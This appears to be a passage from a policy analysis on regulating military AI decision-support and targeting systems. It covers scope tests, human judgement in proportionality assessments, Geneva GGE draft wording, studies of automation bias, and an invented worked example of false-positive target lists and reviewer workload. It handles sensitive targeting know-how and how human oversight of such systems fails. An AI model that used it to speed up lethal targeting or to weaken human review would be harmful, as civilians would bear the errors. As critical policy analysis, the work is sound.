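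A functional test defines which software a rule covers by the task it performs. The rule might list nominating or ranking targets, recommending a weapon and estimating civilian harm. Officials can apply such a list when they buy a system. Adding a person who approves everything doesn't exempt a system, because the software still nominates targets. Most logistics software falls outside the rule. For a rule on decision support, a functional test is a more natural starting point than a test of whether the system can fire a weapon.

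A rule that covers only systems that recommend targets is vulnerable to relabelling. A developer could replace a list of "recommended targets" with red dots on a map, or with scores from 1 to 100, that users would still treat as recommendations. The Israeli military, for example, has described Lavender as a database, which might place it outside such a rule. One remedy is to cover any output that singles out a person or object for possible attack, whatever it is called. A rule extended to every descriptive function would also cover surveillance cameras and photo archives. Language models pose a further problem because their task can change with each request, so a staff officer may use the same program to summarise a report and later to suggest targets.

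### Scope by influence or by risk

A rule could instead cover any system whose output materially affects a decision to use force. This test comes closest to matching how decision support causes harm, because a ranking affects what users look at even when it recommends no strike. The test could also cover an outdated record like the one that placed the school in Minab inside a naval base. Having a person nominally approve the decision would not exempt a system, because the software has more influence on the result when the person contributes less.

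A rule that covers systems based on their influence over decisions is hard to apply, because that influence depends partly on how staff use the software, and an official cannot determine this by inspecting the product. A regulator could ask staff to decide the same cases with and without the system's output, but armed forces would have to cooperate. Staff may also rely on a system more in the rush of a war's first days than they did in exercises, which would bring it under the rule when nobody has time to reclassify it. An armed force could also dispute that a system is covered by pointing to the other information its officers considered.

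Influence is also a hard criterion to limit. If a fuel-management program shows that only one squadron can fly on Thursday, it affects which targets the commander attacks that day. Qualifying the rule with words such as "materially" or "directly" would exclude some of these cases, but states would then argue over what the words mean.

Under a risk test, the likelihood and severity of harm determine whether a rule applies and how strict its duties are. Blanchard and Bruun note that decision-support systems also serve supply, maintenance, conflict forecasting and wargaming, while their use in targeting counts as high-risk. A risk test can treat these uses differently even when the software is identical. It would require little of a classifier that counts lorries in an army's own depot and much more of one that searches a town for targets. Governments that want to regulate dangerous uses without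 slowing down harmless ones would favour a risk test mainly for this reason.

But the armed force that wants to use the system will usually be the one that rates it. That force may count human approval as a safeguard and lower the rating, so here a nominal approver does help it evade the rule. A rating based on exercises may also be wrong for a war in which the number of strikes rises tenfold. And serious harm can start in a component that looks routine, as it probably did with the database behind the Minab strike. Rating each component by the worst outcome it could contribute to would address that problem, but the rule would then cover logistics systems again, because a wrong stock record might lead a planner to choose a less precise bomb.

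### Four systems under the four tests

The results depend on the details of the sample systems. The satellite image classifier labels vehicles and buildings for analysts and has no link to a weapon. The target-nomination tool ranks proposed targets, and an officer must approve each one. The planning assistant runs on a language model, and staff use it to draft strike plans, choose munitions and schedule supply convoys. The air-defence system, like the Patriot, has a manual and an automatic mode. The functional test covers software that nominates targets or recommends weapons.

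| System | Capability: can attack without intervention | Function: nominates targets or recommends weapons | Influence: materially affects a decision to use force | Risk: could cause serious harm to civilians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite image classifier | Outside; arguable if someone links it to a weapon that can fire without approval | Outside, because it only describes | Inside if analysts rely on its labels to build target files | High when searching for targets, low when mapping roads |
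| Target-nomination tool | Outside while nobody can bypass the approval step | Inside | Inside if its ranking affects what officers examine or approve | High |
| Language-model planning assistant | Outside, unless someone lets it direct a weapon without approval | Inside for munitions advice, outside for convoys | Inside for strike plans, arguable for convoys | High for strike plans, usually low for convoys |
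| Switchable air-defence system | Inside in automatic mode, disputed in manual mode | Inside in both modes, because it selects targets | Inside in manual mode, uncertain in automatic mode | High near civilian air traffic, lower in closed airspace |

The capability test excludes the nomination tool, the kind of system described in the most serious reports from Gaza. The influence test misses a system in automatic mode, because the crew no longer decides on each target separately and the software has no such decision to influence. To cover this case, a drafter would have to count the earlier decision to switch the mode on. The risk test covers the dangerous uses of all four systems, but for three of them the result depends on the circumstances. The functional test gives the most consistent results, but it excludes the classifier even when analysts use its labels to build target files.

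Function is therefore the best test of whether a rule should cover a decision-support system, and the other tests have narrower uses. Capability can identify combinations that belong under rules for autonomous weapons. Risk can determine how demanding the duties are. Evidence of influence, such as records showing that officers almost never reject an output, can trigger stricter duties after a system enters service.

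A scope clause along these lines might cover any configuration of software that singles out people or objects for possible attack, ranks them, or recommends how or when to attack them. It would also cover components that automatically supply the software with data about those people or objects, or about civilians nearby. The clause would therefore cover the nomination tool, the air-defence system, and the planning assistant when it drafts strikes. It would cover the classifier once its labels flowed automatically into the nomination tool. It would not cover the convoy schedule or the fuel program, even if the planning software used their data.

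The clause would still have missed part of what went wrong at Minab. Staff reportedly entered the site into Maven themselves, so a rule limited to automatic connections might have covered Maven but not the database with the outdated record. Extending the rule to every record staff consult would cover most of an army's files. A more practical rule would leave out the database and require users of the targeting software to check the age and source of what they enter.

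## Deciding which judgements must stay with people

A rule on military decision-support systems must specify which parts of a targeting decision software may inform and which a person must make. Barring software altogether would rule out casualty estimates that could protect civilians, but only requiring a person to take part would allow the hurried approvals reported from Gaza. A workable rule separates the questions of fact that software can help answer from the legal judgements that depend on the answers. A proportionality assessment, for example, involves both.

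### Estimating harm and judging whether it is excessive

In the brigade's case, suppose population records and phone signals suggest that 36 people are asleep in the flats across the road from the warehouse. A blast model estimates that each has a one in twelve chance of dying if the flats stay standing, so three deaths are expected. The model also estimates a 10 per cent chance that the stored shells explode together and bring the flats down, killing all 36. The average over both possibilities is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 36, or about six deaths.

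Software can estimate the deaths from a strike faster than a tired officer, and can repeat the estimate for a smaller bomb or a different hour. But the estimate depends on accurate inputs, and if displaced relatives have moved in and 70 people now sleep in the building, every figure is too low. The designers also choose which figure the screen shows, which looks like a merely technical choice. The same model could give three deaths, six or 36, and a commander who sees only the first figure will probably think differently about the strike from one who sees the last.

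The system can also compute part of the military advantage. If the warehouse holds 900 shells and the enemy's guns fire 300 a day, destroying the stock might stop them firing for three days. The value of those days depends on the brigade's plans. They could decide the battle if the brigade intends to cross the river on Friday, but would matter very little if it is withdrawing tomorrow.

Nobody can calculate from these numbers whether the expected harm is excessive, because no unit converts lives into days without shelling. A program can produce a score only after somebody has decided how much weight to give each, and that weighing is the judgement the law requires. An armed force may be tempted to set the weights once, in advance, for every strike. Two of the officers Abraham interviewed said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for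 each junior militant whom Lavender had marked. The Israeli military replied that its procedures require an individual assessment of each target and that it does not make these assessments by category. If the officers are right, staff only had to compare the estimated civilian deaths with a preset limit, which a computer could also have done.

A ceiling on expected civilian deaths is better used to decide who must approve a strike. An armed force can require a general's approval for any strike likely to kill more than a few civilians, so that the hardest cases reach senior people. Each strike below the ceiling still needs its own judgement, because even one expected civilian death is excessive if the target has almost no military value.

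A model trained on many past targeting decisions is better suited to flagging possible objections than to approving strikes, though there is a serious argument for giving it the larger role. In its *Galić* judgment of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A model might approximate that person's judgement more consistently than commanders, who vary in temperament and fatigue. But records of what commanders did don't establish whether they were right, and courts have reviewed very few of their decisions. The model could still alert a commander that others had called off similar strikes, and leave the commander to reconsider.

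Distinction involves a similar division between estimates and legal judgements. Software can estimate the chance that a man has carried ammunition to the guns, but whether carrying it amounts to taking a direct part in hostilities is a legal conclusion about his conduct.

### Whether existing law already reserves these judgements

In a 2019 position paper on AI and machine learning in armed conflict, the ICRC argued that people must apply the legal rules, and that AI should serve human decision-makers without replacing them. The argument rests on whom the law binds. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS states that IHL imposes obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Britain's delegate told the group that this article requires judgements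 about expected effects and military advantage, according to the UN transcript of a debate in the final week of the talks.

Israel's delegate disagreed in the same debate. He said that IHL does not require a human determination, and that the text should concern the legal outcome instead of how armed forces reach it. The wording of customary law gives this argument some support. Israel and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I, and the customary rule, as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck word it, requires "each party to the conflict" to assess whether an attack would be disproportionate. One could argue that a party may divide this work between staff and machines as it likes, as long as its attacks are lawful.

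The argument works better for identifying a tank than for judging proportionality. Investigators can often establish after a strike whether the target was a tank. But proportionality requires somebody to weigh the expected harm before the attack, and investigators cannot tell from the outcome whether this was done properly, because an unlawful strike may kill nobody if the bomb fails to explode.

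According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate instead said, before the group adopted its report, that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". The ICRC had similarly told the group that control over a weapon's effects follows from existing rules and is not a new one. They can both say this while disagreeing about what existing law contains. Assuring negotiators that a clause adds nothing new therefore does not settle whether a person must judge proportionality. The ICRC would see a clause expressly requiring this as confirming existing law, but Israel would see it as a new obligation.

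### Which Geneva clauses would carry over

The elements the GGE adopted in September 2026 require "control and human judgement" for autonomous weapons. The 2025 drafts had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel had objected that the older phrase suggested continuous human control over a working system. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it might suggest that a machine could control itself. For decision support, the difference between control and judgement matters more than the order of the words. Decision-support systems chiefly affect judgement, which concerns whether to launch a weapon, rather than control, which mainly concerns what the weapon does after launch.

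The GGE on LAWS listed practical measures under this general requirement. Its December 2025 draft shows what each was meant to do, although delegations kept revising the wording until the last days.

The easiest measure to transfer to decision-support systems requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human" within a responsible chain of command. It already concerns a person's reasoning, so a drafter need only replace the reference to the weapon's functions with one to the system's outputs. The draft also required due regard for ethical considerations. The adopted text dropped that requirement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

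Another measure requires users to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Anticipating effects matters just as much when software recommends the strike. Limits on area and duration make little sense for a tool that only nominates targets. But a time limit also stops a weapon from acting on an outdated human choice, and nominations can become outdated too, so a rule could make them lapse unless somebody renews them against fresh information. Norway argued that making a weapon wait for new authorisation after a set number of engagements keeps its results in line with what people intended. The equivalent in decision support would be a limit on how many targets an officer can approve at once.

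The draft would also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A rule on decision support should do the same. A nomination tool's parameters include the criteria for a match and the score at which a name goes on the list. Adding a new sighting to a file is part of the tool's normal function, but lowering the score because too few names qualify changes who may be killed. Israel wanted to prevent only changes that would violate IHL, since lawful updates can take place within limits set in advance. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the clause allows autonomous functions within parameters a person has authorised. A rule on decision support could also allow lawful updates within limits that people had set.

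Requiring that someone be able to deactivate the system in time makes sense mainly for weapons. Deactivating a drone can prevent a strike, but after a target-nomination tool is switched off, every unit that received its list still has it. A useful equivalent for such tools is a duty to withdraw a faulty output and warn everyone who might act on it.

The last measure in the list confines a weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The ICRC wanted to go further and allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects are military objectives only because of how someone is using them, and that use can end. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service. Applied to decision support, the restriction would bar systems from nominating the brigade's warehouse or any person as a target.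 Drafters who want such a large prohibition should argue for it openly. A more modest response to the ICRC's concern is to require fresher evidence whenever an object is a target only because of its current use.

Finally, the December draft required states to take all these measures into account in design and development as well as use. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch summarises the remaining requirement as people being able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. These omissions would be more harmful in a rule on decision support, because designers decide which data count and which casualty figure appears on the screen long before an officer sees it. A delegation quoted in another United Nations transcript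 had asked for systems adequately "predictable and explainable to inform the human judgment". That standard suits decision support well, because the software's purpose is to inform a person's judgement.

Drafters should be most careful with indirect control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked whether people could exercise judgement and control "in a more indirect manner", for instance before a weapon selects its target. A draft from the final week allowed direct or indirect control, provided that people determined from the anticipated effects that the weapon's use would comply with the law. Norway objected that a single determination before activation could then be enough, although the duty of constant care requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan worried that the determination would replace control instead of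 guiding it.

Indirect control is reasonable in air defence because, as Singapore's delegate pointed out, an incoming threat may leave only seconds, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully. Attacks on a warehouse or a man asleep at home are rarely so urgent. In a rule on decision support, the same wording could cover the sample check that, by the Israeli officers' account, led to wide use of Lavender's list. In that check, people judged the list's average accuracy, not the case against any particular man.

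States also disagreed about whether the measures are compulsory. In the United Nations transcript, the ICRC insists that all of them are necessary, Israel calls them a list of possible examples, and Norway praises the chair's wording for leaving the question open. This ambiguity helped the group agree, but in a rule on decision support it would let an armed force adopt the easiest measures and ignore any limit on how many targets an officer approves at once.

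### Whether "meaningful human control" assumes too much

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The GGE did not adopt it, but campaigners and some states still use it, as does the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from 18 November. "Meaningful" is meant to exclude token roles, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

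Klonowska criticised the phrase for treating the person as a separate judge of the machine. In the warehouse example, the commander may be free to refuse the strike, but the system found the warehouse, ranked it above five other targets and supplied the estimate of three deaths. A commander who accepts all this and then weighs the harm conscientiously is still judging a case that the software largely put together. Later parts of the legal test, such as whether a smaller bomb would be enough, depend on the same information.

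Commanders have always relied on scouts, maps and staff officers, any of which could mislead them, so the criticism is weaker than it may seem. But a staff officer can explain a conclusion, has their own legal duties and may disagree with colleagues. A software system may supply both a recommendation and the evidence a person uses to check it, in which case the check adds very little.

Not all supporters of human control assume an independent judge. Norway's delegate gave a more practical account, in which people must interpret the law, apply it to the facts and be able to apply the result to the weapon, in a form that varies with the circumstances. This account takes for granted that people can find out the facts, so it needs an addition for decision support. Complete independence is unattainable, but a rule can give the person who decides at least one relevant source that the system has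 neither selected nor summarised, such as a recent photograph or a call to an observer near the warehouse.

### Command instead of control

Some writers on military technology prefer the term "meaningful human command" to "meaningful human control". Commanders set objectives and limits, decide what subordinates may do without asking, and answer for the result, but they do not control every soldier's rifle. The Australian researcher Kate Devitt applies this idea to autonomous weapons in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). Devitt bases the proposal on advance care directives, in which patients record what doctors may do if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would likewise decide in advance, with time to deliberate, what a system may do when events move too fast for a person to follow.

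Britain took a similar approach in the GGE, though its delegate did not use the phrase. She said states exercise control over their armed forces as well as their equipment, and warned against focusing on responsibility at a single point in a system's life.

The idea is useful for decision support because it covers the people who set the conditions of work. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza did not choose that pace. Officers said their superiors kept pressing for more targets. A duty that applied only to the person at the screen would not cover the people who made careful checking impossible.

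But the comparison with subordinates is limited, because soldiers bring their own judgement to an order and must refuse one that is plainly criminal, whereas software applies its settings even to cases its designers never imagined. Advance directives also suit decisions that nobody has time to make case by case. When a staff has two days to examine a warehouse, a general's earlier approval of the targeting software is a poor reason to examine the warehouse less. Commanders' duties should therefore supplement a judgement about each attack, and replace it only when there is no time for one.

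### Agency spread across people and systems

In the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Ingvild Bode, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark who co-wrote the 2024 review of decision support, instead treats agency as distributed between people and AI systems. Software influences what people notice and which options they consider, while people influence the software through its design, its data and the way they use it. On this account, there is no moment when a purely human judgement takes over from a purely technical process.

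This describes the reported cases better than the idea of one person supervising one machine. The failures reported at Minab involved analysts, Maven's users and senior commanders, so studying only the person who gave final approval would explain only a small part of the strike.

Lawyers have reason to be wary of the idea, however. If everyone contributed to a decision, each contributor can point to the others, and the software cannot stand trial. Panama's delegate defended human control in the GGE partly because courts need to establish who is responsible when an attack violates the law. But agency can be spread out while duties remain specific. A rule can identify the points at which people shape the result and require the armed force to name someone for each:

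- who decides what counts as a match and what error rate is acceptable
- who decides which information the system shows and which it leaves out
- who sets the number of targets staff must process and the time they have
- who judges that a particular attack is lawful

The person who makes the last of these judgements needs to know what the others decided. An officer who knows that one name in ten on the list is probably wrong has a reason to look harder at each name. Without that figure, the officer may take a name's presence on the list as proof that it belongs there. Naming the people responsible for each judgement would prevent an armed force from treating the final approval as the only human decision that matters, though it would not ensure that those people judge well.

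### Three wordings of a duty

The most modest clause would refer back to existing law:

*States shall ensure that people exercise the judgement international humanitarian law requires when they use decision-support systems in attacks.*

Türkiye and Russia could probably accept this clause. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate said after the GGE's report that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. The clause would be the first in an international text to address decision support as a separate issue, which may help later negotiators. But it would permit almost everything reported from Gaza and Iran. A state that shares Israel's reading of the law could even let software decide whether an attack is proportionate, because under that reading the law doesn't require a human to decide.

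A stronger clause would reserve the legal judgement:

*Before each attack, a person responsible for it shall determine that the target is lawful and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. No output of a decision-support system shall count as that determination.*

A rule that people must judge every target and the proportionality of every strike would still let software find a target, estimate the deaths, recommend a bomb and draft the legal memorandum. But an armed force could not check a sample of names on a target list and count that as a judgement on every name, or treat a score below a set limit as proof that a strike is proportionate. Air defence would need an exception that lets a commander make these judgements when switching the system to automatic mode. The rule's weakness is that an officer could comply in 20 seconds, using only the system's own screen.

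The third wording would add conditions to the second:

*That person shall have relevant information from outside the system, time to consider it, and authority to delay or refuse the attack. States shall designate who sets the system's target criteria, its acceptable error rate and the pace of work, and shall inform the person who decides of those settings.*

This wording would allow the same software but require different working conditions. In Gaza, commanders would have had to provide more reviewers or accept fewer targets. At Minab, someone would have had to check the old database entry against another source, which might have been enough to stop the strike. The wording is the best of the three because it deals with the reasons a person's approval can be a formality, but it is also the hardest to negotiate. Armed forces that bought these systems for speed would have to give some of it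 up, and their lawyers would ask how much time is enough. No single minimum would suit both a parked missile launcher and a block of flats, so the clause would depend on each armed force setting minimum times for different kinds of target and being able to justify them.

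## Estimating how well people check machine advice

All three wordings depend on people noticing when software is wrong, and the third would also require armed forces to justify the time they allow for checking. Whether such a rule protects anyone depends on how many errors people catch.

People who check machine advice may accept it when it is wrong, through automation bias, or reject it when it is right, through algorithm aversion. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003 Patriot air-defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation used to relying on the automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn,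 Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Training crews to distrust their software might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would have been the wrong training for the crew of the Vincennes.

### Cadets and the public take the same test

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

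Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and contradicted their first answer about half the time, so they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched in 20 per cent of rounds, compared with 25 per cent of rounds for those with a middling background and 16 per cent for those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse, although the study compared people with different existing knowledge and did not train anyone. Switching was also sometimes correct, since half of the advice was right.

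Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This comparison group came from all nine countries, not only the United States.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and members of the public did so 9 per cent of the time. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These rates are probably still too low for a regulator's purposes, because wrong advice sometimes confirmed a first answer that was already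 wrong. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where cadets scored 77 per cent and the public 52 per cent, then cadets who had been right switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice about 11 per cent of the time, and members of the public about 35 per cent.

A practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage may therefore reflect skill at the task as well as better judgement about AI, although practice scores did not significantly predict errors in the adjusted analysis. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, more of them were men, and they took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were more common. Knowledge of AI, like practice scores, did not significantly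 predict errors.

The results on rejected advice are harder to use. The researchers report aversion in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. But the researchers seem to have counted as aversion every round in which the advice was right and the participant did not switch, even when the participant's first answer was already right. Only about half of the advice was right, so the cadets' figure would mean they rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. That is implausible for people who had mostly identified the aircraft correctly before they received advice.

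Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey said that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. This made almost no difference to the matched public. It makes sense to pay attention to test results, and a rule could require armed forces to give them to users. In this experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one, so the description also made cadets more likely to accept bad advice. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague, which would also affect how people check target lists compiled by other people.

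### Seeing the evidence and having to remember it

Officer cadets in Australia deferred much less to machine advice. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, cast them as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, each showing an actor with either a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those image-recognition software displays, and the researchers made some of these labels wrong. Fifty-four cadets saw clear footage, and another 27 saw a darker, blurred version.

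The labels had no statistically significant effect on either group. In one series of clear clips, cadets decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. Wrong labels did reassuringly little damage, but correct labels did not give the cadets the help they needed. In the researchers' model, cadets who saw clear footage with a wrong label had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only a 32 per cent chance when the same person held a harmless object, an unusually shaped camera. Correct labels brought no measurable improvement in the model. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed, even though later labels were often right.

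Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the opposite in a simulated drone mission. Their 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to remember which it had been. A robot labelled the image at random, but participants knew only that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. A second experiment produced a similar loss. The paper's discussion reports that participants in both experiments were less willing to abandon a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one, so people may be more likely to resist bad advice to kill than bad advice to hold fire.

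The most likely reason for the difference is that the Australian cadets could see the person and the object while they decided, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion. The studies also differed in pace, participants and type of adviser, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, people will check a label on a live video much better than a prediction that a man is a fighter based on whom he phones. An officer who sees only a score and a name is in a similar position to Holbrook's participants, although Holbrook and colleagues did not model their task on real targeting procedures.

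Research outside the armed forces also suggests that people do not reliably make up for a machine's weaknesses. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had little confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance. People also found these questions hard without help, answering only 19.3 per cent of them correctly. An armed force that sends only the software's doubtful cases to a human reviewer may run into the same problem.

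People catch errors in ordinary work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes seven cases in which working cybersecurity analysts overruled an AI assistant that had reported an attack. In one, the assistant was plainly wrong because it treated malware mentioned only in an alert's reference notes as if it were on the computer. The other six were judgement calls, and five depended on how much weight to give the same type of evidence. But counting disagreements leaves out errors that the analysts accepted.

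Checking is harder when someone is trying to deceive the reviewer, as an enemy often will be. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in intelligence work, cites a test in which expert reviewers judged fabricated threat reports genuine as often as they did real ones. Only ten experts took part. The review found hardly any other direct evidence of how well people check AI output, although almost everyone in the field recommends human oversight.

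### From a survey to an operations room

These experiments show that how well people check machine advice varies greatly with the circumstances, but they do not provide a rate that a negotiator could assume for a real targeting staff. Participants in the aircraft survey gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of nominated targets sees the recommendation first and may never form an independent view. Half of the survey's advice was wrong, while a system that an army considers fit to buy should be wrong much less often. This greater reliability could make people less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

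The survey also measured only errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software gave no warning. Some Maven users reportedly expected the software to flag outdated records. Treating a record as current at Minab because the software had not flagged it would have been an error of omission.

Time pressure and fatigue are also hard to reproduce. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds also hid one of the aircraft's features completely, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone. Some of the Australian cadets complained that their clips were too slow to create urgency. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025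 study of people searching for undersea threats, automatic cues did not improve performance at times of day when participants were alert. Tired participants maintained their detection performance with the cues but became more confident in their false alarms. People on a night shift might therefore benefit most from such software but be least likely to doubt their own mistakes.

Research on trust has included more senior officers, but it does not measure how well they check machine advice. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They said they would trust AI more if it was used for non-lethal purposes, was precise, left some control to people and came under international oversight. An international certificate might therefore encourage officers to check a system less, although nobody has tested this.

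Finally, the experiments tested people who could ignore the advice without harming their careers. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force's procedures may require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Training against automation bias would not change this, because the staff would be following orders.

### An invented example: 680 names and three reviewers

No study supplies a reliable rate, so this example uses invented figures to show how much the rate matters. Suppose a system screens 10,000 people in a district, 2 per cent of whom are combatants, meaning people the armed force may lawfully attack. The system flags 95 per cent of the combatants and 5 per cent of everyone else by mistake.

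Of the district's 10,000 people, 200 are combatants. The system flags 190 of them, but it also flags 490 of the 9,800 non-combatants, so only 28 per cent of the 680 people it flags are combatants. It has still classified 9,500 of the 10,000 people correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate. Most of the flagged people are non-combatants because non-combatants outnumber combatants 49 to 1, so even a 5 per cent error rate among them produces more wrong names than right ones.

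Three reviewers who each work ten hours and divide the names between them have about 2.6 minutes per name. The example assumes that they approve every combatant. If they catch 80 per cent of the wrong names, 98 people who are not combatants stay on the list. If they catch 40 per cent, 294 stay on it. The table compares this case with one that has a better system and one that has a larger population, both with the same three reviewers.

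| Case | Names to review | Time per name | Wrong names left if reviewers catch 80% | Wrong names left if reviewers catch 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 people, 5% of non-combatants flagged | 680 | 2.6 minutes | 98 of 288 (34%) | 294 of 484 (61%) |
| 10,000 people, 1% of non-combatants flagged | 288 | 6 minutes | 20 of 210 (9%) | 59 of 249 (24%) |
| 100,000 people, 5% of non-combatants flagged | 6,800 | 16 seconds | 980 of 2,880 (34%) | 2,940 of 4,840 (61%) |

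A rule that sets a minimum for overall accuracy would allow the first system, even with careless reviewers. A better rule would set a minimum for the share of flags that are correct, measured in a population like the one where the armed force will use the system. In a camp where half the people are combatants, 95 per cent of the same system's flags would be correct. Moving the unchanged software from the camp to the town would make it far more dangerous.

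Reducing false flags from 5 to 1 per cent gives reviewers fewer errors to catch and more time to catch them. If the better system also makes the reviewers less careful, so that they catch 40 per cent of its errors instead of 80, 59 wrong names remain, down from 98. That is only half the improvement the armed force expected. Accuracy requirements are therefore worth having, but they cannot replace checks on the reviewers.

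The third case shows why a rule should also limit volume. With ten times as many people to screen, each reviewer has 16 seconds per name, slightly less than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer reported in Gaza. If the hurry means reviewers catch 40 per cent of the wrong names instead of 80, the number they miss rises thirtyfold, from 98 to 2,940. A limit on the number of names per reviewer per shift would prevent this. The armed force could still screen the larger population, but it would need 30 reviewers to keep the original 2.6 minutes per name.

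Even 2.6 minutes per name may be too short. Allowing 15 minutes for each of the 680 names would take 17 reviewers. A second person checking every name would cut the 98 errors to about 20 if the two worked independently and either could remove a name. But two people who look at the same screen and expect the same result tend to miss the same errors. To reduce the share of wrong names on the list to one in ten, the reviewers would have to catch 96 per cent of the errors.

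The assumption that reviewers approve every combatant is generous. Reviewers could catch all 490 errors by rejecting every name, but the list would then be useless. If more cautious reviewers also rejected a fifth of the combatants, they would wrongly remove 38 from the list, and their commanders would probably press them to approve more. A rule that measures only how many errors reviewers catch would reward indiscriminate rejection, so an armed force should measure wrongful rejections too.

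At the 2023 session in The Hague that Woodcock recorded, Klaudia Klonowska asked whether false positives are the same as collateral damage. They are legally different because collateral damage is harm to civilians near a lawful target, whereas the 98 people in the example would themselves be the targets. An armed force cannot excuse these errors by arguing that the military advantage outweighs them. Additional Protocol I also presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, although it does not express doubt as a percentage.

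### Whether the law implies a speed limit

At the same session, Neil Davison of the ICRC suggested asking whether IHL sets a speed limit. If the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, as the ICRC holds, they need time to do so. The law may therefore restrict how fast software can drive decisions to attack, even though no treaty mentions speed.

Such a limit would cap approvals per person, not the speed of the computer. In the invented example, if a proper check takes 15 minutes, three reviewers can approve at most 120 names in ten hours, however many the system produces.

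States that deny that IHL requires a human determination, as Israel did in Geneva, would reject the argument's premise. Others could accept the argument but disagree about the number, because the law requires only feasible precautions, and feasibility depends on the circumstances. A commander might argue that a fast campaign leaves no time for longer checks, though that argument is weak when the attacker has chosen the pace.

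Delay can also be dangerous. If ten hours pass between the last check and the strike, a family may have moved into the building. A limit should therefore protect the time people have to examine a case, while letting armed forces act quickly once they have made a sound and recent judgement. The ICRC similarly calls for armed forces to design and use these systems in ways that allow "sufficient time and space" for human deliberation.

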